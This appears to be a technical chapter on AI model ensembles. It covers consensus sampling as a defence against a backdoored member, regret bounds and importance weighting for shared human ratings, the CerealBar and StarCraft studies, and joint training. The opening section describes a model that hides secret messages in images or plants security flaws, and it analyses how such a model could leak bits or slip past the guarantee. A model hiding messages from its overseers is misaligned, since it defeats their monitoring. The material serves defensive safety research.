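### Consensus sampling

Voting protects against a faulty minority only if the members' outputs can be compared, so it doesn't work for most text and images. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues proposed a method that instead compares the probabilities the models give to an output. They were concerned about harms that nobody can detect by inspecting an output, such as a security flaw planted in a long program or a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking picture. A model that encodes a message has to favour pictures that carry it, so it gives its own picture a much higher probability than models that don't encode one would.

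The method is called *consensus sampling*. It uses k members, and the developer assumes that at least s of them are safe, without having to know which. The developer also sets R, the largest number of attempts. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Pick a member at random and let it produce an output.
2. Work out the probability that each of the k members gives to this output.
3. Return the output with probability (average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities).
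4. Otherwise, discard it and start again. After R failed attempts, abstain, which means giving no answer.

Suppose k = 3 and s = 2. If the members give an output the probabilities 0, 0 and 0.9, the two lowest average 0, so the algorithm never returns it. Only one member could have produced that output, and that member may be the unsafe one. If the probabilities are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the two lowest average 0.15 and all three average 0.2, so the algorithm accepts the output with probability 0.15 / 0.2 = 0.75. The algorithm always accepts an output to which all three members give the same probability.

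The guarantee follows from multiplying two numbers. In any one attempt, the chance of drawing a given output is the average of all k probabilities. Multiplying this by the acceptance probability leaves the average of the s lowest. In the example, 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15. The s lowest probabilities can't have a higher average than those of the s safe members, whichever members those are. So in one attempt, the algorithm is no more likely to return an unsafe output than the safe members are on average. With R attempts, the risk can grow by a factor of R at most:

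risk of the ensemble ≤ R × average risk of the s safest members

If two of three members each produce a planted security flaw once in a million replies, the risk over ten attempts is at most one in 100,000, whatever the third member does. This bound holds for every definition of "unsafe", so nobody has to specify one.

The robot at the junction shows how this algorithm differs from the other rules. Two members give left a probability of 0.8 and right 0.2, while the third gives left 0.01 and right 0.99. In each attempt, the algorithm returns left with probability (0.01 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.405 and right with probability (0.2 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.2. The third member can't raise the chance of a right turn in one attempt above 0.2, but it can make left less likely, so more attempts fail and the robot tries again. When the robot does move, it turns right about a third of the time, compared with a fifth under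 the first two members alone. With five attempts, it fails to reach a decision about 1 per cent of the time.

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on pictures. Two of their three sources were ordinary copies of the image model Janus-Pro-7B, and the third used the same model to hide a 20-digit number in each picture. Picking a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned one. It abstained on 37 per cent of the prompts when allowed one attempt and on none when allowed four.

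That last figure was partly luck. The third source gave a probability of zero to every picture but its own, so the two lowest probabilities for an ordinary picture were zero and its normal probability. Each attempt therefore had a 50 per cent chance of success, and all four attempts should fail on about 6 per cent of prompts, or about two in 30. With so few prompts, the true rate of unsafe pictures could be as high as 12 per cent by the test's margin of error, so the proof is better evidence of safety here than the experiment.

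### What the guarantee depends on

The two honest sources in that test were the same model, so they gave every picture the same probability. Separately trained models overlap far less. Kalai and colleagues measure overlap by taking the lowest probability that any safe member gives to each possible output and adding these up. The total is 1 for identical models and 0 for models that never produce the same output. If two of three members are safe and their overlap is 0.2, the probability that the algorithm abstains after R attempts is at most 0.9^R, which is 35 per cent for 10 attempts and 4 per cent for 30. But allowing 30 attempts raises the bound on the algorithm's risk to 30 times the risk of the safe members.

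For long texts, the overlap can be close to zero. Suppose one of three members writes a reply of 200 tokens, and the other two give each token a probability just 10 per cent lower than the first did. These differences multiply, so the other two give the whole reply a probability about 1.4 billion times lower. With s = 2, the chance of accepting it is about one in 470 million, even though nothing is wrong with the reply and each word might well be likely under all three members. Consensus sampling is therefore much better suited to choosing among a few actions or writing a short answer than to writing an essay.

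Kalai and colleagues suggest ways to increase the overlap. For example, several large models could write short hints for one small model, which would then write the reply. The small model would have to be too limited to hide anything in the reply. They leave most of this to later research.

The method also needs the exact probability that every member assigns to every candidate, and enough members that are safe on the prompt in question. Consensus sampling works well against a hidden trigger planted in one model, because the other models don't respond to it. It works poorly against prompts that trick models into ignoring their safety training, since the same prompt often works on many models. Each answer can also leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits of information, where R is the number of attempts, or about 2.3 bits with four attempts, and this leakage adds up over repeated use.

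The most important limitation for an ensemble trained on human feedback is that the guarantee only compares the ensemble with its safest members. If all three members have learned to write the same misleading but pleasing reply with probability 0.3, the algorithm accepts that reply whenever it is sampled. Members trained against the same reward model could easily share such behavior.

Abstaining is also a practical problem, because users want an answer. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version that never abstains. After R failed attempts, it keeps the s rejected outputs with the highest acceptance probabilities. From these, it returns the one whose k − s largest probabilities have the highest sum. The paper reports better safety and more usable answers than the original method.

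But the change can remove the protection. Suppose k = 3, s = 2 and there are two attempts. The first produces an output with probabilities 0, 0 and 0.9 under the three members, and the algorithm rejects it. The second produces an output with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which the algorithm rejects a quarter of the time. If it does, both outputs are on the shortlist, and because k − s is 1, the algorithm compares only the largest probability of each. It therefore returns the output with 0.9, which the original method would never return. The paper's proof treats the chance of reaching this last step as negligible. That is true if the members overlap a good deal and there are many attempts, but for long texts from separately trained models, the algorithm would reach it almost every time.

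## What can each member learn when people rate only the combined action?

Every member that could have taken the combined action can learn from its rating. The rating provides no evidence about the other members' proposals, because nobody saw them carried out.

To state the problem exactly, suppose member i gives action a the probability πᵢ(a) in some situation. The combining rule turns the members' probabilities into the ensemble's own, P(a). The ensemble then takes one action, A, and a person gives it the rating r(A). If member i had been in charge, its average rating would have been

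Σ πᵢ(a) × r(a), summed over all actions a

Computing this sum requires a rating for every action the member might have taken, but the person has rated only one. At the delivery robot's junction, for example, two members gave left a probability of 0.8 and the outvoted member gave it 0.01. The outvoted member's average is 0.01 × r(left) + 0.99 × r(right). The robot turned left, so the person's rating supplies r(left), which has a weight of only 0.01, and r(right) remains unknown. Counterfactual credit, which measures how the result would have changed without a given member, depends on the same missing ratings.

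### What a shared rating is good for

If turning left at this junction is bad, it is bad whichever member proposed it. Penalizing the outvoted member for the turn is therefore less unfair than it looks, since the penalty makes that member less likely to choose left. A good rating for left would be even more useful to that member, because it would correct its mistake in voting against the turn. One human rating can train all the members.

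The size of each correction is harder to get right. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a good rating raises the member's internal score for the action and a bad rating lowers it, by an amount proportional to 1 − πᵢ(A). When a person rates the left turn as bad, the two members that gave it a probability of 0.8 get a correction of 0.2, and the outvoted member, which gave it 0.01, gets 0.99. The two members that favored the turn should get the larger correction. The outvoted member can hardly become less likely to turn left, yet its correction stays near the maximum however often people repeat the rating. Because the same network controls what the member does in other situations, these large, useless corrections can make its behavior there worse.

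The usual remedy is *importance weighting*, which multiplies the correction by πᵢ(A) / P(A), the member's probability for the action divided by the ensemble's. If the robot picks a member at random, P(left) is 0.54. The corrections become 0.30 for the members that gave turning left a high probability and 0.02 for the one that gave it a low probability. *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (Suhr and Artzi, 2022), the field test in the game CerealBar, used a ratio of this kind partly to keep negative ratings from causing runaway corrections. It capped the ratio at 1.

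Without the ratio, shared ratings also make the members more alike. Suppose the ensemble turns left 70 per cent of the time and right 30 per cent, and people rate left 0.5 and right 1.0. Unweighted training pulls every member towards choosing each action in proportion to the ensemble's probability of taking it multiplied by its rating. That product is 0.35 for left and 0.30 for right. Because left got more ratings, each member would end up turning left 54 per cent of the time, even though people rated right twice as high. Further rounds of rating would shift the balance towards right, but by then the members would have lost much of the variety that made them worth combining.

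### What it leaves out

A bad rating doesn't show what would have been better. If the robot has five possible actions and training lowers the score for left, the simple rule raises the other scores in proportion to the probabilities the member already gave those actions. The member's old second choice gains most, with no evidence that it is any good. (Bad ratings are still worth having. Suhr and Artzi's agent learned more slowly when they threw them away.)

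A minority's better proposal may also never be tested. If turning left is bad, enough bad ratings will eventually turn the majority against it. But if turning left is acceptable and turning right would be excellent, people rate the left turn as good, the majority becomes more confident in it, and the robot never turns right.

With text, people may rate a reply that no member would have written, like the "New Orleans" that came from blending "New York" and "Los Angeles". A bad rating then doesn't make clear how either member should change. Training the "New York" member on it could even lower the probability that member gives to the word "New", making its own answer less likely.

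The combined action also determines which situations people rate. If a member would have taken a quieter road but the ensemble took another, that member gets no ratings for how it drives on the quieter one. Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of learning mostly from others' behaviour in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*. They trained ensembles of ten agents on 55 Atari games and four simulated robot tasks. One agent acted in each episode and all ten learned from the results, so nine tenths of each agent's experience came from the others. In most of the games and three of the robot tasks, the individual agents did worse than a single agent that had learned from the same amount of experience, all of it its own.

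To find the cause, Lin and colleagues trained pairs of agents on identical data, 90 per cent of which came from one agent's play and 10 per cent from the other's. The agent that had played less did much worse, by a margin about as large as the gap between a single agent and an ensemble member. A majority vote after training often made up for the members' weakness, but not in every game. Using fewer members, or having them share part of their networks, improved each member but made voting help less.

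These agents learned from exact game scores, and they took turns instead of voting. In a voting ensemble, a member that usually agrees with the majority would learn mostly from actions it would have taken anyway. A member that is often outvoted would be in the same position as the weaker agent in each pair.

### The price of seeing one outcome

The theory of *prediction with expert advice* provides a way to measure how much the missing ratings hinder learning. An algorithm makes T decisions, each time using the advice of N experts, here the ensemble members, to choose one of K actions. Every action has a loss between 0 (good) and 1 (bad). The algorithm's *regret* is its total loss minus the total loss of the expert that did best over all T decisions.

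The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of feedback. With *full feedback*, the algorithm sees the loss of every action after each decision, as an investor can look up the price of shares they didn't buy. An algorithm called Hedge starts with equal weights on the experts and multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−η × loss) after every decision, where η is a small positive number. It then follows an expert drawn at random according to the weights. With the best choice of η, its expected regret is at most

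√(T × ln N / 2)

With *partial feedback*, the algorithm sees only the loss of the action it took, as a doctor sees how a patient responds to one treatment but not to the alternatives. (The field calls this bandit feedback, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit".) Wu and Lu's router was in this position, because it learned only about the reward model it had picked. For partial feedback, Auer and colleagues published the EXP4 algorithm in 2002, with an expected regret of at most

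√(2 × T × K × ln N)

For 10,000 decisions, five actions and ten members, the two bounds are 107 and 480. The ensemble's average loss per decision therefore exceeds its best member's by at most about 0.01 with full feedback and 0.05 with partial feedback.

Part of this difference comes from the proofs. The textbook's simpler proof for Hedge gives a bound of 215, and its proof for EXP4 uses the same method, so the fair comparison is between 215 and 480. These differ by a factor of √5, and closing the gap takes five times as many ratings, or one for each possible action. The number of members matters much less, since going from ten to a hundred raises the bound for EXP4 only from 480 to 679.

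These are worst-case bounds, which hold even if somebody chooses the losses to mislead the algorithm. *Improved Regret Bounds for Bandits with Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Eldowa and colleagues, 2024) proves a tighter bound that depends on how much the members disagree. Its measure of disagreement is 0 when all members give the same probabilities and 1 for two members that put all their probability on different actions. The measure can't exceed K − 1 or N − 1, whichever is smaller. This fits the intuition that when all members agree on an action, rating it rates them all. Partial feedback hurts learning when members disagree, which is when an ensemble was supposed to help.

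### How EXP4 divides one rating

EXP4 draws its action at random from the weighted average of the members' probabilities. Suppose two members with equal weights assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 to turning left, so the robot turns left with probability 0.6. It turns left, and a person rates the turn as bad, a loss of 1. EXP4 divides this loss by the probability of the action and records 1 / 0.6 = 1.67 for turning left and 0 for every other action. It then multiplies the 1.67 by the probability each member gave to turning left, so the first member's loss is 0.9 × 1.67 = 1.5 and the second's is 0.3 × 1.67 = 0.5.

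One rating can't establish that the second member has shown better judgement. The table shows the charges if both turns are equally bad.

| What the robot does | Probability | Charge to first member | Charge to second member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns left | 0.6 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Turns right | 0.4 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| Average | | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Over many ratings, the two members come out equal, as they should. If right is a good turn instead, its charges are 0 and the averages become 0.9 and 0.3, which are the losses the members would have had on their own. The general reason is that an action's charge contains a division by P(a), and the action comes up with probability P(a), so the two cancel:

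Σ P(a) × (πᵢ(a) / P(a)) × loss(a) = Σ πᵢ(a) × loss(a)

The right-hand side is the quantity that seemed impossible to estimate at the start, with losses in place of ratings. EXP4's estimate of it is correct on average, even though people rate only the actions the ensemble takes.

The drawback is that the loss estimates are noisy. If the robot takes an action that had a probability of 0.01 and a person rates it as bad, EXP4 records a loss of 100. To limit the effect of this noise, the algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps. With ten members, five actions and 10,000 ratings, the best learning rate η is about 0.0096, so an estimated loss of 1.5 reduces a member's weight by only 1.4 per cent. A developer with a few hundred ratings would learn very little about which member to trust.

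How the developer turns ratings into numbers also affects whether the algorithm tries new actions. If a bad rating counts as 1 and a good one as 0, untried actions keep a recorded loss of zero and look better as the others accumulate losses, so the algorithm eventually tries them. If a good rating counts as 1 instead, every tried action looks better compared with the untried ones. According to the textbook, the algorithm can then get stuck on a mediocre action unless it also takes random ones.

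### Actions that the ensemble never takes

The cancellation works only if P(a) is above zero for every action that a member might take. A majority vote violates this condition because an outvoted action has zero probability, so it receives no ratings to reweight.

The ensemble could sometimes act at random. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) proves a theorem for a learner that has to learn from actions somebody else chose, which is close to a member's position. If every action has a probability of at least ε each time, the regret that the learner's own choices would have had is at most

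√(2 × T × ln K / ε)

With 10,000 ratings and five actions, the bound is 401 if all actions are equally likely (ε = 0.2). If the ensemble acts at random one time in ten and otherwise follows its vote, ε is 0.02 and the bound rises to 1,269. The learner would then need ten times as many ratings to get the same guarantee per decision. The theorem also compares the learner only with the best single action used in every situation. A policy that has to choose different actions at different junctions needs many more ratings.

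Random actions may be acceptable in a game, but a delivery robot that picks one turn in ten at random is a nuisance at best. An exercise in the textbook shows that if the algorithm can take one action and see the loss of another, and each action's average loss stays fixed, its regret needn't grow with the number of decisions. Partial feedback raises regret in that setting because the algorithm otherwise has to take an action to learn about it. A developer can send one written reply to the user and have a rater judge a different one, but it is much harder to rate a turn that a robot didn't make.

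### Members that are still learning

EXP4 moves weight between members but doesn't improve them. Its guarantee compares the ensemble with what each member proposed during the run. It doesn't cover how good a member could have become if it had chosen the actions itself and learned from them.

*Learning to Use Learners' Advice* (Singla, Hassani and Krause, 2017) studies this gap in a setting where only the chosen expert receives feedback. If the expert that would eventually be best starts slowly, its early losses lead the selection algorithm to choose it less often, so it gets less feedback and improves even more slowly. The paper proves that, without some coordination, no selection algorithm can guarantee that its regret per decision shrinks to zero in this setting, even if the experts use a standard method such as Hedge. Its solution is to let the selection algorithm sometimes withhold feedback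 from the expert it has chosen.

Shared ratings avoid the worst version of this problem because every member can learn from every rating, but the ensemble still chooses which actions are rated. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* analyses EXP4 with experts that learn from its importance-weighted losses, and adds some random actions so that no probability is too small. The bound on regret then grows as T^(2/3) instead of √T. Halving the bound on regret per decision therefore takes eight times as many ratings, compared with four times as many for ordinary EXP4.

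*Corralling a Band of Bandit Algorithms* (2016) gives guarantees for a similar arrangement, in which a master algorithm passes importance-weighted losses to several learning algorithms. The guarantees require the learners to be stable, which means they must still perform well despite the noise that the weighting adds. The paper also mentions a less wasteful version for cases where several learners are likely to make the same decision. Policies in an ensemble often do so, at least when they choose among a few actions.

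### Why the correction fails for long text

Importance weighting suits a robot with five actions. For a written reply, the weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens, so it has the same problem as consensus sampling. If a member gives each of 200 tokens 0.9 times the probability that the ensemble gave it, the weight is 0.9^200, or about 7 in 10 billion, and the member learns almost nothing from the rating.

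The weights still average 1 over all the replies the ensemble might write, so a few rare replies must have enormous weights to balance the many tiny ones. Suppose that at every step of a 200-token reply, the ensemble gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and a member gives them 0.81 and 0.19. The ratios of the member's probabilities to the ensemble's are 0.9 and 1.9. The average squared ratio is 0.9 × 0.9² + 0.1 × 1.9² = 1.09 for one token, and 1.09^200, or about 31 million, for the whole reply. By a common rule of thumb, about 31 million ratings of the ensemble's replies are therefore worth as much as one rating of the member's own, which makes the correction useless at the prices people charge for judging text.

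Capping the ratio, as Suhr and Artzi did, removes the enormous weights but doesn't raise the tiny ones. They also computed a ratio for each single action, such as one step forward or a turn to the left. A developer could do the same with text by giving each token its own ratio and the rating of the whole reply. The weights would stay reasonable, but the member would learn how to continue sentences that it might never have begun.

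Asking people to rate smaller pieces helps more. The textbook describes a similar choice for finding a route through a network, where an algorithm may see either the total length of its route or the length of each section. If people rated every sentence, and a sentence had 20 tokens, the weight in the first example would be 0.9^20, or about 0.12, which is usable. But raters would have much more work, and a sentence that is fine on its own may still be part of a misleading reply.

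### Comparing two of the ensemble's outputs

If people compare two outputs of the ensemble, a member learns of a better alternative to the worse one, which it can't learn from a single bad rating.

Comparisons can also do without importance weights. Wu and Lu trained their policy with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns straight from pairs of replies. For each pair, the penalty is

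−ln σ(β × (g₁ − g₂))

where σ is the sigmoid function and β is a constant that developers choose. For the preferred reply, g₁ is the logarithm of its probability under the policy now, divided by its probability under the starting model. For the rejected reply, g₂ is the same quantity. The ensemble's probabilities don't appear, so each member can have a penalty of its own whoever wrote the replies, as the members of an ensemble of reward models do.

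However, this penalty can't be used to tell which members deserve credit. If each member is measured against its own starting point, g₁ and g₂ are zero for every member before training. The penalty is then 0.69 whether a member would have written the preferred reply or the rejected one, because DPO measures only how training has changed the member, not what the member proposed.

When people compare two outputs, both still come from the ensemble. Under a majority vote, the outputs are the same action, so there is nothing to compare. If the ensemble chooses at random, with a probability of 0.9 for its most likely action and 0.1 for one other, the two outputs are identical 82 per cent of the time. Two long replies will nearly always differ in wording, but both may lack the one point that a minority member would have made. If both outputs are bad, the comparison still favours the less bad one.

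### What the person sees

Importance weighting needs the ensemble to choose at random, and random choices are hard to judge. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained an agent in Minecraft from a person's live signals of approval and disapproval. In theory, their learning rule required the agent to choose each action at random according to its probabilities. They instead had it always take the most probable action, because a mixed sequence of actions would have been difficult for the trainer to rate.

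That agent had only one policy. An ensemble that picks a different member at every step could be even more erratic, starting along one member's route and then turning back to follow another's. In conversation, it might be brisk in one reply and chatty in the next, and a person might rate the change of manner instead of the advice. Keeping one member in charge for a whole task, as Lin and colleagues did for each episode, would make the behaviour more coherent.

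Delayed feedback makes frequent switching worse. Arumugam and colleagues assumed that their trainers reacted about a second late, and they spread each signal over the actions that led up to it. If an ensemble switched members during that time, the signal would be spread over actions chosen by more than one member.

People's standards also change with the behaviour they see. Arumugam and colleagues built on earlier user studies in which people praised a correct action less often once the agent did it reliably. The feedback was closer to "better than usual" than to a fixed score for the action. With an ensemble, "usual" means what the group normally does. Suppose two members have mastered a turn and keep outvoting a third that hasn't. The robot gets the turn right every time and the person stops praising it, so the third member gets no feedback on a turn it still has to learn.

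## What happened when people trained a voting ensemble by rating it?

Suhr and Artzi had people train a voting ensemble in CerealBar, a game in which a leader and a follower collect sets of matching cards. The ensemble followed instructions much better after eleven rounds of training. But they didn't test a single network or an ensemble whose members each learned from separate ratings, so the results don't show how much voting helped or how much sharing the ratings hurt performance.

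### Ten networks steering one follower

A person played the leader and typed instructions for the follower. The follower could step forward or backward, turn left or right, or stop, which ended the instruction. While it moved, the person could press a button for good or bad, or reboot the follower if it went badly off course.

Ten separately trained neural networks controlled the follower. At each step, every network voted for the action it considered most probable, and the ensemble drew one action at random with the probability

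P(action) = e^(votes for that action) / (sum of e^(votes) over all five actions)

| Split of the ten votes | Leading action | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 99.9% | 0.03% |
| 7 to 3 | 97.9% | 1.8% |
| 6 to 4 | 87.5% | 11.8% |
| 5 to 5 | 49.5% | 49.5% |

This is close to a plain majority vote unless the networks are almost evenly split. When nine of the ten networks vote for the same action, the ensemble takes the action the tenth voted for only about once in 3,000 tries, so people almost never saw or rated it.

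### Turning button presses into rewards

People pressed the buttons whenever they liked, so Suhr and Artzi had to work out which action each press rated. They subtracted 0.2 seconds from the time of each press to allow for reaction time, a correction they took from *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), and assigned the press to the action under way at the corrected time. For example, if the follower starts turning left at 3.0 seconds and stepping forward at 4.0, a press at 4.1 seconds counts as 3.9 and is assigned to the left turn.

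Each good press counted as +1 and each bad press as −1. An action's reward was +1 if its presses added up to more than zero and −1 if they added up to less. Actions with no presses, or with presses that cancelled out, got no reward and were left out of the training data.

That left only 63.1 per cent of actions with a reward. People often wait to see where the follower is heading before they judge it, so a rating may apply to several earlier steps. Suhr and Artzi therefore gave each unrated action the reward of the next rated one, if there was one within the next eight actions. They did not pass back bad ratings of the stop action, because a follower that stops too early may have done everything right until then. They also discarded everything the follower did after picking a card that earned a bad rating.

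Spreading the rewards raised coverage to 82.2 per cent. In a manual check of 100 instructions, about 7 per cent of the rewards were wrong, no more than before. In an ensemble, however, spreading also makes it less clear which networks earned a rating, because different majorities may have chosen the steps that share it. A network can receive a penalty for a step it voted for because of a later step it voted against.

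### Training on the pooled ratings

After each round of games, Suhr and Artzi trained ten new networks from scratch on all the data so far. The data included 8,790 instructions from games between two people, in which every action by the human follower counted as good. Training one network took about 29 hours on a single graphics card, so each round took about 290 hours of computation.

No network in round six was the successor of a particular network in round five, so no member had a track record to credit or blame. Each rating labeled an action in a situation, and every new network could learn from it. This avoided the question of how to divide credit among members, but the data still covered only actions that the ensemble or a human follower had taken.

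The size of each correction depended on the reward and on an importance weight:

weight = min(1, probability of the action now / probability when the follower took it)

The paper does not specify whether these are the probabilities of the vote or of a single network. Its notation suggests the vote, but the corrections must use each network's own probabilities. A tiny change to a network almost never changes which action it ranks first, so the vote usually stays the same and provides no gradient for training. The weights could use either. The README of lil-lab's *clif_cb*, the code released with the paper, does not settle the question.

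The choice of which probability to divide by can matter. Suppose seven networks voted for a left turn, which gave it a probability of 0.98, and a new network gives it 0.5. Dividing by the vote's probability gives a weight of 0.51. Dividing by the probability from an old, outvoted network, say 0.2, gives 2.5, which the cap reduces to 1. This weight is about twice as large, and it doesn't account for how the ensemble chose the actions that people rated.

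### Eleven rounds of games

The main experiment ran for eleven rounds, with 3,368 games and 46,573 instructions, and cost about $16,000. To measure accuracy, Suhr and Artzi had workers watch replays of 800 instructions per round and judge whether the follower had carried them out. They counted every reboot as a failure.

Accuracy rose from 66.7 to 82.1 per cent, with most of the gain in the first six rounds. Reboots fell from 15.2 to 8.7 per cent of instructions. Players agreed that the follower had completed all its tasks after 27.7 per cent of games in the first round and 59.8 per cent in the last.

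Some of this gain could have come from the players, who also had eleven rounds of practice. Over those rounds, for example, they asked for one card at a time more often and gave fewer instructions involving several cards. Suhr and Artzi therefore brought back the first ensemble and randomly assigned players to it or to the last one, without telling them which they had. The first ensemble now scored 70.4 per cent, although nothing in it had changed, and the last scored 83.6. Players' adaptation explains about a fifth of the overall gain, and the ensemble's own improvement was about 13 points.

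The follower also improved when tested on recorded instructions from games between people, where players could not adapt to it. Its score, which is lower the farther it stops from the right place, rose from 39.7 to a peak of 46.4.

Six of the seven types of error that the workers counted became less common, all except taking an inefficient route. Ratings of the combined action may be poorly suited to correcting this error. A person who sees the follower reach the right card by a detour may well press "good", and nobody sees the shorter route that a minority of the networks might have voted for. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

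Players also kept praising the follower as it improved, whereas people in some earlier studies had stopped. The share of actions with a good rating rose from 44.9 to 60.3 per cent. However, players who rated at least 75 per cent of their instructions could join an expert group with bonuses 50 per cent higher, so unpaid users might behave differently.

### Which parts of the method mattered

In a second experiment, Suhr and Artzi compared five versions of the method over five rounds, with 200 games per version in each round. Four versions started from the same ensemble, which scored 70.6 per cent.

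| Version | What was different | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Spread ratings | Nothing (the method of the main experiment) | 80.3% in round three, 81.0% in round four |
| Direct ratings | No spreading to unrated actions | 78.1% in round three, then caught up |
| Good ratings only | Bad ratings and reboots discarded | 76.8% in round four |
| Fewer demonstrations | About a quarter of the human instructions at the start | 34.8% in round one, 64.2% after five rounds |
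| Demonstrations only | More games between people instead of ratings | Similar to spread ratings (three rounds only) |

Spreading the ratings helped only a little, and only early on. Starting with fewer demonstrations still allowed fast learning, but players rated only 2 per cent of the first round's games positively.

Discarding bad ratings lowered performance by about 4 points in round four. This probably overstates the value of bad ratings, because Suhr and Artzi discarded them before spreading the good ones to unrated actions. For example, the follower might make a wrong turn, get a bad rating, correct itself and get a good rating three steps later. With the bad rating gone, the wrong turn would count as unrated and receive the later good rating. The version trained without bad ratings therefore also learned from some mistakes that were labeled as good.

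Comparing demonstrations with ratings gives some indirect evidence about the drawback of shared ratings. A demonstration gives every network a good action to copy, even one the ensemble would never have chosen. Ratings apply only to actions the ensemble chose, yet they worked about as well. That restriction can't have been crippling in this game, though ratings also target the mistakes the follower actually makes, which may have made up for it.

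### The comparisons that are missing

None of the versions used a single network. The ten networks shared a design and training data, so they probably differed only because of randomness in training. Their vote may therefore have been only slightly better than one of them alone.

Finding out would have been fairly cheap. Around an accuracy of 80 per cent, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 3-point difference takes roughly 2,800 judged instructions per version, or about 200 games. The average game cost $2.91 and each judgement 7 cents, so a single-network version would have added less than $1,000 to two experiments that cost nearly $33,000 together. (This treats instructions as independent. Those from the same player tend to be alike, so the real number would be somewhat higher.)

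To measure how much worse the networks learned because they shared ratings, researchers would have to train another ensemble in which each network learns from ratings of its own proposals, over several rounds and with the same total human effort. Suhr and Artzi did not run this comparison either. Their experiment shows that ten networks can improve together on ratings of their joint actions, at least with five possible actions, frequent feedback and thousands of demonstrations to start from.

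### Five advisers for one StarCraft fighter

An earlier and much smaller study had less success. In *Human Guided Ensemble Learning in StarCraft*, Verstraeten, Jaspers and colleagues trained an ensemble of five learners to control one fighter in the video game StarCraft. The fighter loses if it rushes at its opponent but can win by moving down, then right, and shooting from behind some trees.

Five people watched the same fighter, each advising a different learner. The learners chose the fighter's actions by rank voting, except that one action in ten was chosen at random. When a person praised an action, only that person's learner received the praise, whether or not it had favoured the action. All five learners also received the game's reward, based on the two fighters' remaining health and the time taken. People could give only praise, and could give it only during the first 5 of 200 fights.

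The fighter learned faster with one expert adviser and one learner than with no advice. With five experts and five learners, it ended up slightly better than with the single expert, but took about as long to get there as with no advice. The experts were five of the paper's authors, who had practised giving feedback. Neither of two groups of non-experts clearly beat learning without advice.

Verstraeten and colleagues suspect that the advisers were poorly coordinated. The software scored each action by treating the fighter's horizontal and vertical positions separately, so praise for moving down at one spot also made moving down more attractive at other spots with the same horizontal or vertical position. A single adviser could compensate by switching to praise for moving right at the proper moment, but five advisers switched at different moments, which made it less clear where the fighter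 should turn. A comparison of the groups supports this explanation, though only weakly because there were just three. Members of the slowest group all gave about the same amount of advice, while one or two people gave most of the advice in each of the other two.

The single expert trained one learner and each group of five people trained five, so the study changed both the number of people and the number of learners. Without a condition in which five people advise one learner, or one person advises five, it can't show whether the extra people or the ensemble slowed learning. It does show that giving each member its own human adviser isn't enough to solve the problem, since all five advisers still reacted to the same combined action.

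### Chatbots built from several models

Many more people have rated chatbots that combine several models. Serban, Sankar and colleagues (2018), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)*, built one from 22 models for an Amazon competition. Each model could propose a reply, and a selector usually chose which one the user heard. At the end, the user scored the conversation from 1 to 5.

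One version of the selector learned directly from these scores, using more than 5,000 conversations. Every reply in a conversation got the same score, corrected by an importance weight for how likely the selector had been to choose it. Because the selector treats a whole reply as one action, the weight stays usable even when the reply is long. But this training only changes which model's reply is chosen, so a low score for a dull reply doesn't improve the model that wrote it.

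The team's best version averaged 3.15, compared with 2.92 for all teams in the competition. This comparison is between complete systems built by different people, so we can't attribute the lead to the ensemble or to how the selector learned.

In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared a mixed chatbot with each of its models alone, a comparison the CerealBar study lacks. The chatbot picked one of three models at random for each reply. They tested it on the entertainment platform of their company, Chai Research, and gave each model to a separate group of users. After 20 days, the mixed chatbot's users were more engaged than those of any single model, and more of them were still coming back.

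Frequent switching between members evidently didn't drive these users away, though it could have made the chatbot seem erratic. Each model could see the whole conversation, including the others' replies, which may have helped the chatbot stay consistent. Users of an entertainment app may also enjoy variety that would annoy someone seeking advice. Lu and colleagues measured how much people used the chatbot, not how they rated it, and didn't train any of the models on the results.

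## Why not train all members together on the ensemble's score?

*Joint training* trains all the members together to make the ensemble's output, which is all that people see and rate, as good as possible. It usually produces a worse ensemble than *separate training*, in which each member learns on its own and the developer combines the members afterwards. Under joint training, members can make large errors that cancel on the training examples but cancel less well on new ones.

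The best evidence comes from supervised learning, where every training example has a known right answer, called a label. There is much less evidence about human ratings and language models.

### Errors that cancel

Suppose several members each predict a number. Member i predicts fᵢ, the average prediction is m, and the right answer is y. A member's error has two parts:

fᵢ − y = (fᵢ − m) + (m − y)

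Square both sides and average over the members. The product of the two parts averages to zero, because the members' distances from their own average always add up to zero. Rearranging what is left gives an identity that Krogh and Vedelsby published in 1994:

(m − y)² = average of (fᵢ − y)² − average of (fᵢ − m)²

The ensemble's squared error is the average of its members' squared errors minus the variance of their predictions. Separate training minimises only the members' errors, whereas joint training minimises the full difference and so also rewards variance among the members.

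Suppose the right answer is 1.0 and two members predict 0.9 and 1.1. The member error and the spread are both 0.01, and the ensemble's error is 0. If the members predict 5.9 and −3.9 instead, each is wrong by 4.9. The member error and the spread are then both 24.01, but the ensemble's error is still 0. Joint training minimizes only the ensemble's error, so it does not favor the first pair over the second.

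The difference shows up on new examples. If one member's prediction is 5 per cent too high, the first pair's average moves by about 0.02, but the second pair's can move by 0.15. If one member fails altogether, the other member's prediction is still good in the first pair but useless in the second.

### Which member gets corrected

When training uses the average of the members' raw outputs, it pushes every output in the same direction by the same amount. The slope of the ensemble's squared error with respect to one member's prediction is 2 × (m − y) / M, where m is the average prediction, y is the target, and M is the number of members. The member's own prediction affects this slope only through the average.

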